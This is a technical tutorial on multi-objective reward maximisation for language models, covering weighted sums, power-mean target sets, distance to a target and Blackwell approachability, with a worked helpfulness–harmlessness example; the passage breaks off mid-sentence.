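# Target sets in multi-objective reward maximisation: measuring distance to the set, and what follows when no policy can reach it

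## Reward vectors and the outcomes a policy can reach

Multi-objective reward maximisation means training one system to score well on several measures at once. A chat assistant, for example, should be both helpful and harmless, but improving one score often lowers the other. Designers usually handle this conflict by maximising a weighted sum of the scores. They can instead choose a *target set*, a region of score combinations that count as good enough, and train the system to bring its average scores as close to that region as possible. The mathematics goes back to a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1956, and *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applied it to training language models on human feedback. Both approaches need an account of which combinations of average scores a system can achieve.

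### Policies, rewards and the penalty for drift

A *policy* is a rule that turns each situation into a probability distribution over actions, and a *reward* is a number assigned to the action taken. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the desired temperature. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and π(y | x) is the probability that policy π answers x with y. In the standard set-up, the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's earlier responses.

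Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers estimate one from people's choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

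A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy until its responses score highly on the reward model. With m objectives, annotators compare responses on each objective, and developers fit m reward models r₁, …, r_m. Xiong and Singh argue that this is easier for annotators, since two essays are simpler to compare on clarity or correctness than overall.

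The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every harmlessness score does not change the predicted choices, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Xiong and Singh set zero by convention, requiring a known baseline policy to earn the same fixed constant, on average, on every objective. They also assume that all rewards lie between 0 and some upper bound. The position of zero does not affect which policy maximises a weighted sum, because moving it adds the same constant to every policy's total. But it does affect which policies meet a demand such as "harmlessness of at least 1".

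Training starts from a model π_ref that already writes competent text, and the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. A policy that chases its scores too hard can drift into responses that score well and read badly. The common safeguard, as Lambert describes it, is to subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from its starting point:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over prompts x, and over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

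The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π can give a response that π_ref never gives. A weight β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the starting model.

The *reward vector* S(π) collects all of this, one entry per objective:

S_i(π) = E_π[r_i(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), for i = 1, …, m.

Here E_π is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The same penalty is subtracted from every entry, so drift lowers all the scores by the same amount. Because the entries are averages, a policy with a good reward vector can still give some very bad responses.

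### The achievable set

The *achievable set* contains every reward vector that some policy, or some random mixture of policies, can earn. Suppose a system tosses a biased coin before each response, using policy A with probability λ and policy B otherwise. With β = 0, its average reward on each objective is λ times A's average plus (1 − λ) times B's. By varying λ, the system can earn every vector on the line segment between A's and B's reward vectors. The achievable set is therefore convex, because it contains the line segment between any two of its vectors.

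Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that for problems with finitely many situations and actions, the set of reachable reward vectors is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner is the reward vector of a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response in the same situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if a designer's overall score improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic ones, where K is the number of objectives.

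The example that will run through the following sections has two rewards, helpfulness s₁ and harmlessness s₂, and no penalty unless stated. Imagine that every prompt allows three responses. A reckless but useful answer earns (1.5, 0), a flat refusal earns (0, 3), and a useless and harmful answer earns (0, 0). Mixtures of the three fill a triangle:

s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 0, 2·s₁ + s₂ ≤ 3.

The sloping edge from (1.5, 0) to (0, 3) is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where neither reward can rise unless the other falls. The point (1, 1) lies on this edge, and a system reaches it by answering usefully two times in three and refusing the rest.

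With the penalty, the point halfway between two reachable reward vectors may not be reachable. Suppose the starting model answers usefully half the time and refuses half the time, and β = 0.5. A policy that always answers usefully then has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so it loses 0.35 on both rewards and earns (1.15, −0.35). One that always refuses earns (−0.35, 2.65). The point halfway between these two vectors is (0.40, 1.15), which no policy earns. The even mixture of the two policies is the starting model, which has no penalty and earns (0.75, 1.5).

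So the achievable set is no longer convex, but a mixture of policies still earns at least the average of their rewards, on every reward. This is because the KL divergence of a mixture is never larger than the average of the divergences of its parts, a fact that Xiong and Singh's convergence proof uses. The set becomes convex if we add every vector that is no better, on any reward, than one already in it. For any two vectors u and v in the enlarged set, there are policies A and B that do at least as well as u and v respectively. The mixture of A and B does at least as well as the corresponding average of u and v, so that average is in the enlarged set too. The enlargement doesn't change how close policies can get to the target sets considered here. Raising a reward never takes a vector further from these sets, so each added vector is no closer to the target than the achievable vector that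 is at least as good on every reward.

### Weighted sums and what they select

According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most work on aligning language models to several objectives reduces the rewards to a single number. The standard reduction is a weighted sum. The designer picks non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1 and trains the policy that maximises

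w₁·E_π[r₁] + … + w_m·E_π[r_m] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

which is the same as w₁·S₁(π) + … + w_m·S_m(π). The method has a real guarantee behind it. If all the weights are positive, the result lies on the Pareto frontier, because, as Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put it, no objective could improve without a loss on another. In the other direction, Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise, every point of the frontier maximises some positively weighted sum.

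Although each point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, choosing the weights may not determine which point a maximiser reaches. In the example, let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. The useful answer is then worth 1.5w and the refusal 3(1 − w), so the maximiser always refuses when w is below 2/3 and never refuses when w is above it. At exactly 2/3, which is the weighting (2, 1) before scaling, every point on the frontier has the same value, so maximising the sum does not select among them. The balanced outcomes are optimal only at this weighting. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and conclude that weighted sums give a designer poor control even where they cover the whole frontier.

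*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises a different objection to weighted sums, which is that fixed weights provably miss parts of a non-convex frontier. This happens when the system cannot randomise between policies. Suppose the example had a fourth response worth (0.5, 1) and randomising were forbidden. Neither extreme response would beat it on both rewards, yet no weights would select it. A network with a limited set of reachable behaviours may be in a similar position. If the system can toss a coin between policies, it can reach an outcome of (0.5, 2), which matches the fourth response on the first reward and beats it on the second.

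The KL penalty removes the ties because it bends the frontier. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that under the penalty each choice of weights has exactly one best policy. For single-step problems they give this policy in closed form, with the probability of a response y proportional to π_ref(y)·exp[(w·r₁(y) + (1 − w)·r₂(y)) / β]. With the starting model above, the best policy gives a useful answer with probability σ((4.5w − 3)/β). Five evenly spaced weights give the following reward vectors.

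| Weight on helpfulness | Outcome with β = 0 | Outcome with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | (−0.33, 2.65) |
| 0.25 | (0, 3) | (−0.26, 2.64) |
| 0.5 | (0, 3) | (0.16, 2.34) |
| 0.75 | (1.5, 0) | (0.99, 0.93) |
| 1 | (1.5, 0) | (1.18, −0.11) |

The right-hand column has no ties, but its spacing is very uneven. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 covers about 21 times the distance of the step from 0 to 0.25. A weaker penalty makes the spacing more uneven. At β = 0.05, the chance of a useful answer rises from 10% to 90% as w goes from about 0.64 to 0.69, so a designer who tried weights in steps of 0.1 would skip this range.

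Jiang and colleagues found the same unevenness in trained systems. They fine-tuned a small language model (half a billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward for quality, another for factual faithfulness, and a penalty weight of 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the widest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 5.9 times the narrowest. Their method, which estimates how fast the outcome moves as the weight changes and spaces the weights accordingly, reduced the ratio to 2.9. That figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.4, but the relative spread of the gaps, a steadier measurement, also fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

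Even with perfect spacing, the designer has to choose weights, which don't directly specify outcomes. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of (0.75, 0.25), and gets a model that behaves differently from what the user had in mind. In the running example without a penalty, those weights produce (1.5, 0), with no harmlessness at all, which is probably not what anyone means by "three times as important". Finding better weights by trial also takes a lot of computation because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the basic method needs a separate training run for every new set of weights.

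Kim and colleagues respond by keeping the weights and limiting the number of policies. Their algorithm builds a small portfolio that contains, for every possible weighting, a policy whose weighted sum is close to the best available. A user can then inspect a few real models and choose one. This is a sensible way to reduce the work, but the guarantee covers only weighted sums, so a portfolio can meet it without containing a balanced policy. In the unpenalised example, the two extreme policies already form a perfect portfolio because, for each weighting, at least one of them is optimal, but neither offers any balance.

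Qiu and colleagues prefer a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation. It measures how far each reward falls below the best value it could reach alone, multiplies each gap by a weight, and minimises the largest result. In the example, those best values are 1.5 and 3. Equal weights select (0.5, 2), where both gaps equal 1, and weights of (0.8, 0.2) select (1, 1). With this formula, every point on the frontier is the only optimum for some choice of weights, but the designer still has to know the frontier to find those weights.

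### Naming the outcome instead

A designer who wants a harmlessness of at least 1 could set that as a constraint. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this approach on the ground that objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization". Its method maximises one primary objective and imposes a lower bound on each of the others. In the example, maximising helpfulness with a lower bound of 1 on harmlessness gives (1, 1) directly, and changing the bound moves the outcome along the frontier by a predictable amount.

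Target sets take the idea further, because no objective has to be primary. The designer specifies a region of acceptable reward vectors, either by setting a minimum for each reward or by requiring a certain level for some average of them, and any policy whose vector falls in the region is acceptable. Some policy always maximises a weighted sum, but there may be no policy that reaches a target set. In the triangle, exactly one point gives at least 1 on both rewards, and none gives at least 1.2 on both, since 2 × 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.6 and the limit is 3. With real reward models, the designer doesn't know the limit in advance and can easily set a target just out of reach. Training will still return some policy, but the designer then has to work out how good it is.

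## Target sets and the squared distance to them

To judge a policy that misses its target, a designer needs an exact target and a way to measure the miss. Xiong and Singh take their targets from one family of sets:

W = {z ≥ 0 : M_p(z) ≥ c}, where M_p(z) = (α₁·z₁^p + … + α_m·z_m^p)^(1/p) and p ≤ 1.

Each point z in the set is a reward vector with no negative entries. The *weighted power mean* M_p(z) combines these entries into one number. The weights α₁, …, α_m are positive, add up to 1 and express how much each objective matters. The *target level* c is the lowest combined reward that counts as good enough. The *aggregation exponent* p controls how much a high reward on one objective can make up for a low reward on another.

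### What the exponent does

With p = 1 the combined reward is an ordinary weighted average. The formula has no direct meaning at p = 0 or p = −∞, so its limits take over there:

M₀(z) = z₁^α₁ × … × z_m^α_m, and M_−∞(z) = the smallest of z₁, …, z_m.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, use the same family to combine the interests of several people. They match p = 1, 0 and −∞ to utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare, three standard ideas in welfare economics. They note that the weights have no effect at p = −∞. So a designer who looks only at the lowest reward can't also make helpfulness count twice as much as harmlessness.

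If every reward equals c, the combined reward is also c, whatever the exponent and the weights. So c has the same units as the rewards, and a system that earns exactly c on every reward just meets the target. The exponent affects the combined reward only when the rewards differ. With two equally weighted rewards, a small gain in z₁ makes up for a loss in z₂ that is (z₂/z₁)^(1−p) times as large. At (0.5, 2), this factor is 1 for p = 1, 4 for p = 0 and 16 for p = −1.

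The extreme case is a reward of zero on one objective. The vector (0, 2c) is in the set when p = 1, and (0, 4c) is in the set when p = 0.5. When p ≤ 0, no score on the second objective can make up for a zero on the first. The formula then contains log 0 or 1/0, so Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adds a small amount to every reward and takes the limit as that amount goes to zero. In this limit, the combined reward is zero.

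In the running example with equal weights, the best outcome slides along the Pareto frontier as p falls.

| p | Best outcome | Its combined reward | Share of useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 2) | 1.125 | 33% |
| 0 | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.06 | 50% |
| −1 | (0.88, 1.24) | 1.03 | 59% |
| −∞ | (1, 1) | 1 | 67% |

For p = 1 the combined reward is (s₁ + s₂)/2, and a system that always refuses maximises it. For p = 0 it is √(s₁·s₂). On the frontier s₂ = 3 − 2s₁, so the system maximises s₁(3 − 2s₁). This product peaks at s₁ = 0.75, where the combined reward is √1.125 ≈ 1.06. For p = −∞ the system raises the lower reward until the two are equal, at (1, 1). For any p below 1, the best outcome has s₂/s₁ = 2^(1/(1−p)).

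The values in the third column decrease from top to bottom because a power mean never decreases as p increases, as Pardeshi and colleagues prove. For the same weights and level, lowering p can therefore shrink the target set but never enlarge it. Among the exponents in the table, a level of 1.2 is reachable only for p = 1.

### Why power means, and which one

Cousins derives power means from conditions on how to combine the welfare of several groups. A gain for one group must count as an improvement, relabelling the groups must make no difference, and small changes in welfare must not cause jumps in the result. The ranking of two options must not depend on groups that fare equally well under both, or on the unit used to measure every group's welfare. Doubling every group's welfare must double the result, and the result must be 1 when every group's welfare is 1. Only power means satisfy all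 of these conditions. The restriction to p ≤ 1 comes from the fairness principle that bringing everyone closer to an unchanged average never makes things worse. Cousins concludes that power means are "effectively the only reasonable family".

That argument is weaker for objectives than for people. There is a moral reason to even out people's welfare, but nobody is wronged when a chat assistant scores lower on humour than on harmlessness. The argument also assumes comparable units, but a point of helpfulness need not be worth the same as a point of harmlessness. Even the condition about unaffected groups is doubtful here, because how much harm a designer would accept for better help may well depend on how truthful the help is, even when both options are equally truthful. The better case for the family is practical, since one formula covers both the average and the minimum and has convenient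 geometry.

A designer still has to choose p, and Pardeshi and colleagues propose inferring it from past decisions. Their method takes pairs of options, each option with its list of utilities, and a record of which one the decision-maker preferred, then finds the p that fits best. The number of comparisons it needs grows as log d if the weights are known and as d·log d if they are not, where d is the number of people. They tried the method on simulated data and on a food charity's allocation decisions. It assumes that the decision-maker has a consistent rule of this form, which a team training its first chat assistant may not have.

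Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe how to postpone the choice by building a small portfolio of policies that stays close to optimal across a wide range of aggregation rules, and letting people choose among the policies. A portfolio that covers low exponents has to include a balanced policy, unlike one that covers only weighted sums.

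### Convexity

Every set in the family is convex, and raising a reward never takes a vector out of it. To see why, remove the outer power from the condition M_p(z) ≥ c. As *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), a paper on fair allocation, points out, the power 1/p preserves order when p is positive and reverses it when p is negative. The condition is therefore equivalent to

sign(p)·(α₁·z₁^p + … + α_m·z_m^p) ≥ sign(p)·c^p,

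or, when p = 0, to α₁·log z₁ + … + α_m·log z_m ≥ log c.

Each term on the left increases with its reward, so raising a reward preserves the inequality. Each term is also concave when p ≤ 1, meaning that its graph never lies below the line segment between any two of its points. A sum of concave functions is concave, so if two vectors satisfy the inequality, every vector on the line segment between them does too. For p = −∞, the condition is that every reward is at least c, and both properties follow directly.

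When p > 1, the target set is not convex. For example, with p = 2 and equal weights, the vectors (1.41c, 0) and (0, 1.41c) both have a combined reward of about c, but the vector halfway between them, (0.71c, 0.71c), has only 0.71c. Such a target would encourage a system to neglect one objective completely, and a vector could have two nearest points in the set.

### The largest reachable level

Target sets contain the same information as a combined reward, even though each one only separates good enough from not good enough. A policy π reaches W exactly when M_p(S(π)) ≥ c, so some policy reaches W exactly when c is no larger than the maximum of M_p(S(π)) over all policies. The largest reachable c equals that maximum, and the policies that reach it are exactly the ones that maximise the combined reward, as Xiong and Singh remark. The third column of the table above therefore also lists the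 largest reachable levels.

This turns maximisation into a search. Suppose a designer can test whether a given level is reachable, and knows one level that is and one that isn't. Testing the level halfway between them halves the uncertainty about the maximum, and ten such tests reduce it about a thousandfold.

At lower levels, the target is much less selective. With p = −∞ and c = 0.9, the acceptable outcomes in the running example form a triangle with corners at (0.9, 0.9), (1.05, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.2). Training can stop at (0.9, 0.9) even though (1, 1) is better on both rewards. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights never produces such an outcome. A target set doesn't provide this guarantee unless the level is at the limit or something else breaks the ties.

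### Other shapes of target

A target set need not be defined by a power mean. The simplest alternative sets a separate threshold for each reward, W = {z : z_i ≥ b_i for every i}, which is the case p = −∞ when all the thresholds are equal. In the running example, thresholds of 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness are reachable, since 2 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.9 is below the limit of 3. Thresholds are common in work on language models. *Taxonomy MultiObjective Alignment* (2025), a survey of 47 methods, treats constraint-based methods as one of its four main categories. For example, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) maximise a primary objective subject to such thresholds, and train directly on pairwise preferences without scoring individual responses.

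*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) drops the primary objective and allows any convex target set. Its goal is a random mixture of policies whose expected long-run measurements lie in that set. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, also allow any closed convex target, and they measure an agent's performance by the distance between its average return vector and the set. Xiong and Singh's formulation derives from theirs.

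Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, go further from maximisation. They worry that an agent which maximises a slightly wrong objective will take extreme or nonsensical actions to do it. So they give the agent an *aspiration set*, a convex region for the expected totals of several measurements, and they don't assume that more of any measurement is better. One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of k euros, the set is

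{(o, a, k) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, k ≤ o + a = 10}.

An eleventh orange takes the agent out of this set, which could never happen with Xiong and Singh's targets.

Dima and colleagues assume a known model of the environment, with finitely many situations and no way to return to an earlier one. Before acting, their algorithm estimates which expected totals are still achievable from each situation. At every step it randomises over actions and passes a smaller aspiration to the next situation, always keeping that aspiration achievable. If the original aspiration was achievable, the policy is certain to fulfil it. Usually many policies would, and the algorithm can use that freedom to prefer cautious actions. This makes ties between policies an advantage, although they look like a defect when more is always better. The guarantee covers only achievable aspirations, and measuring distance to the target provides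 a way to handle slightly over-ambitious targets, which this method lacks.

### Projection and distance

The *projection* of a reward vector s, written Π_W(s), is the point of W nearest to s. The distance from s to W is

D(s) = ‖s − Π_W(s)‖ = the minimum over z in W of √((s₁ − z₁)² + … + (s_m − z_m)²).

A nearest point exists because W is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary. There is only one because W is convex. If there were two, the point halfway between them would also be in W and would be closer to s than either.

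The case p = −∞ is the easiest to work out. The target is {z : z_i ≥ c for every i}, and the squared distance is a sum with one term per reward, so each z_i can be chosen separately. If s_i is already at least c, the best choice is z_i = s_i, at no cost. Otherwise it is z_i = c, at a cost of (c − s_i)². Hence

Π_W(s)_i = max(s_i, c), and D(s)² = max(c − s₁, 0)² + … + max(c − s_m, 0)².

The quantity max(c − s_i, 0) is the *shortfall* of reward i, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared shortfalls. If each reward has its own threshold b_i, the formula is the same with b_i in place of c.

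For p = 1, the condition α·z ≥ c, where α·z is the weighted average of the rewards, describes everything on one side of a straight line (or of a plane, with more rewards). The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, which here means moving in the direction of α. Xiong and Singh work out this case too:

Π_W(s) = s + max(c − α·s, 0)·α/‖α‖², and D(s)² = max(c − α·s, 0)²/‖α‖².

With two equally weighted rewards, ‖α‖² = 1/2, so the squared distance is twice the square of the average's shortfall.

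The half-plane formula leaves out the requirement z ≥ 0. It is still correct when s has no negative entries, since the projection only raises rewards. But a penalty for drift can push a reward below zero. In the running example with β = 0.5, the policy that always refuses earns (−0.35, 2.65), an average of 1.15. With c = 1.2, the formula gives a distance of 0.07 and a nearest point of (−0.30, 2.70), which is not in W. The nearest point in W is (0, 2.65), at a distance of 0.35.

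The squared distances below are for the running example with no penalty, equal weights and c = 1.2. The case p = 0 has no simple formula, but a numerical search finds the nearest point easily.

| Outcome | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| (0.75, 1.5) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.44 |

The values in each row never decrease from left to right, because the target sets shrink as p falls. The outcome (1, 1) is equally far from all three sets, since (1.2, 1.2) is the nearest point in each. A system that always refuses meets the target for the average, but it is as far from the target for the minimum as a system that never refuses.

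There is another way to compute the distance, which ties it to weighted sums. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, writes the distance to a convex set as a maximum over directions. For the sets in this family, the formula becomes

D(s) = the maximum over u of [(the minimum of u·z over z in W) − u·s],

where u ranges over lists of non-negative weights with length ‖u‖ at most 1. For any such weights, every point of the target has a weighted sum of at least some minimum, and s may fall short of it. The distance is the largest gap that any choice of weights can produce. Take p = −∞, c = 1.2 and the outcome (0.75, 1.5). All the weight should go on helpfulness, where the target requires at least 1.2 and the system earns 0.75. The gap is 0.45, and its square is the 0.20 in the table.

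### Why square it

Training now has a definite aim, which is to minimise D(S(π))² over policies. Squaring doesn't change which policies are best, because the square of a non-negative number rises with the number. It does make the quantity easier to minimise. Plain distance has a kink at the edge of the target, where its slope jumps to zero. The squared distance flattens out gradually, and its gradient has a simple form, which *Nearest Ω-stable matrix via Riemannian optimization* (2020) states for closed sets in general, wherever the nearest point is unique:

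∇D(s)² = 2(s − Π_W(s)).

The formula follows from a short argument. Move s by a small step h. The old projection is still a point of W, so the new squared distance is at most

‖s + h − Π_W(s)‖² = D(s)² + 2(s − Π_W(s))·h + ‖h‖².

Applying the same argument from s + h to s gives a lower bound that differs from this only by terms of order ‖h‖². The difference is this small because the projection never moves further than s does, a fact that *Randomized Optimal Consensus of Multi-agent Systems* (2011) lists among the standard properties of convex sets. The same fact makes the gradient continuous.

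The gradient shows which rewards to improve, since the squared distance falls fastest in the direction Π_W(s) − s. With p = −∞ and c = 1.2, this direction is (0.45, 0) at the outcome (0.75, 1.5), so only helpfulness matters. At (1, 1) it is (0.2, 0.2), so both rewards matter equally. With p = 0, the direction at (0.75, 1.5) is about (0.16, 0.09), so harmlessness matters too, though less than helpfulness. No entry can be negative, because if the projection had a lower reward than s on some objective, raising that reward to its value in s would give a nearer point that is still in W.

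The squared distance is also convex. Let s and t be two reward vectors with projections u and v. The midpoint of u and v is in W, and its distance from the midpoint of s and t is at most the average of the distances from s to u and from t to v. The same holds for any other weighted average of s and t, with the same weights for u and v. So the distance to W is convex, and squaring a non-negative convex function keeps it convex.

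This carries over from reward vectors to policies. With or without a penalty, a mixture of two policies earns at least the corresponding mixture of their reward vectors. Extra reward never increases the distance, because adding the same extra to the original vector's projection gives a point of W that is just as close to the new vector. So a mixture's squared distance is no larger than the weighted average of its parts' squared distances, and every local minimum over policies is a global one. But developers can change response probabilities only through a network's parameters, and the problem is generally not convex in those parameters.

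Squaring also makes one large shortfall count more than several small ones with the same total. A shortfall of 0.4 on one reward gives a squared distance of 0.16, while shortfalls of 0.2 on two rewards give 0.08. These comparisons depend on the units in which each reward is measured. Inside the set the distance is zero, so surplus makes no difference. With p = −∞ this applies to each reward separately, so a system with rewards (1, 3) is exactly as far from the target of 1.2 as one with rewards (1, 1.2).

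### Choosing a zero point

These calculations treat a reward of 1.2 as meaningful in itself, but preference comparisons determine each reward only up to an added constant. If a second harmlessness model fits the same comparisons but gives scores that are all 1 higher, the rewards in the running example become (s₁, s₂ + 1), and the policy with the highest minimum reward changes. Its rewards on the original scale move from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.33), and the system gives the risky, useful answer 89% of the time instead of 67%. For p = 0, the frequency of that answer rises from 50% to 67%. For p = 1, the policy stays the same, and only the largest reachable c changes, from 1.5 to 2.

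Under Xiong and Singh's convention, where a baseline policy earns the same average reward k on every objective, the target level measures improvement over the baseline. With p = −∞, a level of k + 0.3 requires a gain of at least 0.3 on each objective. This is a reasonable target, but the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline picks the example's three responses equally often, it earns (0.5, 1) in the original units, and the policy with the highest minimum earns (0.83, 1.33), a gain of about 0.33 on each reward. If the baseline answers usefully half the time and refuses otherwise, it earns (0.75, 1.5), which is already on the frontier. No policy can then improve both rewards, so no level above k is reachable and the best policy is the baseline itself.

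For exponents between −∞ and 1, the constant k also matters. With the baseline still at (0.75, 1.5) and p = 0, the best outcome in the original units is (0.25, 2.5) when k = 2 and (0, 3) when k = 3. The second is the same as for a plain average. Adding a large constant to every reward makes the rewards nearly equal in proportion, and a power mean of nearly equal numbers behaves like an average. So a designer could choose the geometric mean to protect the weaker objective, then lose that protection by adding a constant that seems harmless. Cousins makes a related complaint about machine learning generally, that there is no clearly neutral way to turn a loss into a utility. Cousins adds that for losses without an upper limit, there is in general no way to get a non-negative utility without changing the optimal solution.

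Power means with most exponents require non-negative rewards. As *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains, power means of negative numbers may be undefined and may lose the curvature that makes the sets convex. For example, the geometric mean of −2 and −2 would be √4 = 2, so a system that does badly on every objective would get a good score. Xiong and Singh assume non-negative rewards, but some average rewards in their experiments are negative. The minimum is safer because it makes sense for negative rewards and the sum of squared shortfalls works without change.

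### Averages and single responses

A policy meets a target if its average reward does, even if no single response does. Suppose a policy tosses a coin to choose between a response worth (2, 0) and one worth (0, 2). Its average is (1, 1), so it meets a demand for at least 1 on both rewards, although every response scores 0 on one of them. Similarly, the policy that earns (1, 1) in the running example gives a reckless answer two times in three and a refusal the rest of the time, so no user sees a response that is both helpful and harmless.

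The alternative is to combine the rewards of each response first and then take the average. Xiong and Singh first define a combined reward for a single response, but their target sets apply to the averaged vector. The two approaches agree when p = 1. For lower exponents, the combined reward is concave, so the average of the combined rewards is never more than the combined reward of the averages, and the target set is the more lenient standard. In the running example with p = 0 or −∞, every response has a combined reward of zero, so every policy also scores zero under the stricter standard of averaging the combined rewards.

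If the example gains a fourth response, a cautious partial answer worth (0.8, 0.8), the achievable set stays the same because that point already lies inside the triangle. A system trained to average 1 on both rewards must never give the cautious answer, since (1, 1) is on the frontier and any use of that answer would pull the average off the frontier. A system trained to maximise the average of each response's lower reward would give the cautious answer every time, scoring 0.8 instead of 0. For a medical question, most people would probably want the second system.

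The average is also taken over prompts, so a model can score poorly on harmlessness for the few prompts where harm is likely and make up for it with very high scores on prompts about recipes. Dima and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit because it concerns expected totals. Under that guarantee, an agent told to buy ten oranges fulfils the instruction if it buys twenty half the time and none otherwise.

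A designer can train on a combined reward for each response, but according to Xiong and Singh, the existing method for this takes a lot of computation because it needs retraining whenever the aggregation parameters change. A designer can also keep the target set and add an objective that scores each response separately, such as a reward of 1 if the response has a harmlessness of at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Requiring an average of 0.95 on this objective means that at most one response in twenty may fall below the threshold. With only the original three responses, that requirement limits helpfulness to 0.075. Adding the cautious answer doesn't raise this limit, since its harmlessness of 0.8 is also below the threshold, but lowering the threshold to 0.8 would allow a helpfulness of up to 0.835.

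## When a target set is approachable

In the running example, the equation of the triangle shows that no policy earns 1.2 on both rewards. Designers of real systems don't have such an equation, so they need a general condition for when a target is reachable. Blackwell found one in 1956 for a harder problem, in which an opponent also influences the rewards. The condition is much simpler without the opponent, but the reasoning behind it is easier to see in the harder problem.

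### Blackwell's repeated game

Two players, the agent and the opponent, play the same game round after round. In each round the agent picks an action i and the opponent picks an action j, neither seeing the other's choice first. The agent then receives a vector r(i, j) with one reward per objective. Both players may randomise, and a list of probabilities for a player's actions is a *mixed action*. If the agent uses the mixed action x and the opponent uses y, the expected payoff is

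r(x, y) = the sum over all i and j of x(i)·y(j)·r(i, j).

The opponent need not be a person or have goals. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, calls it Nature and assumes nothing about its behaviour, so the agent's strategy must work against every possible sequence of moves.

A target set W is *approachable* if the agent has a strategy that drives the distance between the agent's average payoff and W to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Perchet's formal version also requires that for any tolerance there is a number of rounds, the same against every opponent, after which the average is very likely to stay within that tolerance of W. The agent may base each move on everything that has happened so far, and no single round's payoff has to lie in W.

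With only one reward and a target of "at least c", repetition would add nothing. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers that case:

max over x of min over y of r(x, y) = min over y of max over x of r(x, y).

The left side is the value when the agent commits to a mixed action and the opponent replies, and the right side is the value when the opponent commits first. The two values are equal, so an agent that can secure c by replying can also secure it with one fixed mixed action. Blackwell asked how much of this holds when the payoff is a vector.

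### Why the order of moves matters

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example in which the theorem's analogue fails. The agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks a number y in the same range, and the payoff is (x, y). The target is the diagonal, where x = y. The agent can reach it by matching y if it sees y first, but if it has to commit first, the opponent can play whichever of 0 and 1 is further from x. The distance from (x, y) to the diagonal is |x − y|/√2, so the opponent can always make it at least 0.35.

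When the game is repeated, the agent can approach the diagonal by choosing any first move and then copying the opponent's previous move. After T rounds, the agent has played the same numbers as the opponent, except that its own first move replaces the opponent's last one. The two averages therefore differ by at most 1/T, so the average payoff is within 1/(T√2) of the diagonal, or 0.007 after 100 rounds. Perchet mentions the same trick in forecasting, where always predicting the previous outcome is enough to make the average prediction match the average outcome.

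Abernethy and colleagues call a set *satisfiable* if the agent has a single mixed action whose payoff lies in the set against every mixed action of the opponent. They call it *response-satisfiable* if, for each mixed action of the opponent, the agent has a reply whose payoff lies in the set. The diagonal is response-satisfiable but not satisfiable. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the theory to several target sets at once and uses the same terms.

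The same thing can happen with a target that, unlike the diagonal, has thickness, such as "at least 1 on both rewards". Suppose an assistant can't tell whether a user is honest or malicious until after it has answered, and its rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are as follows.

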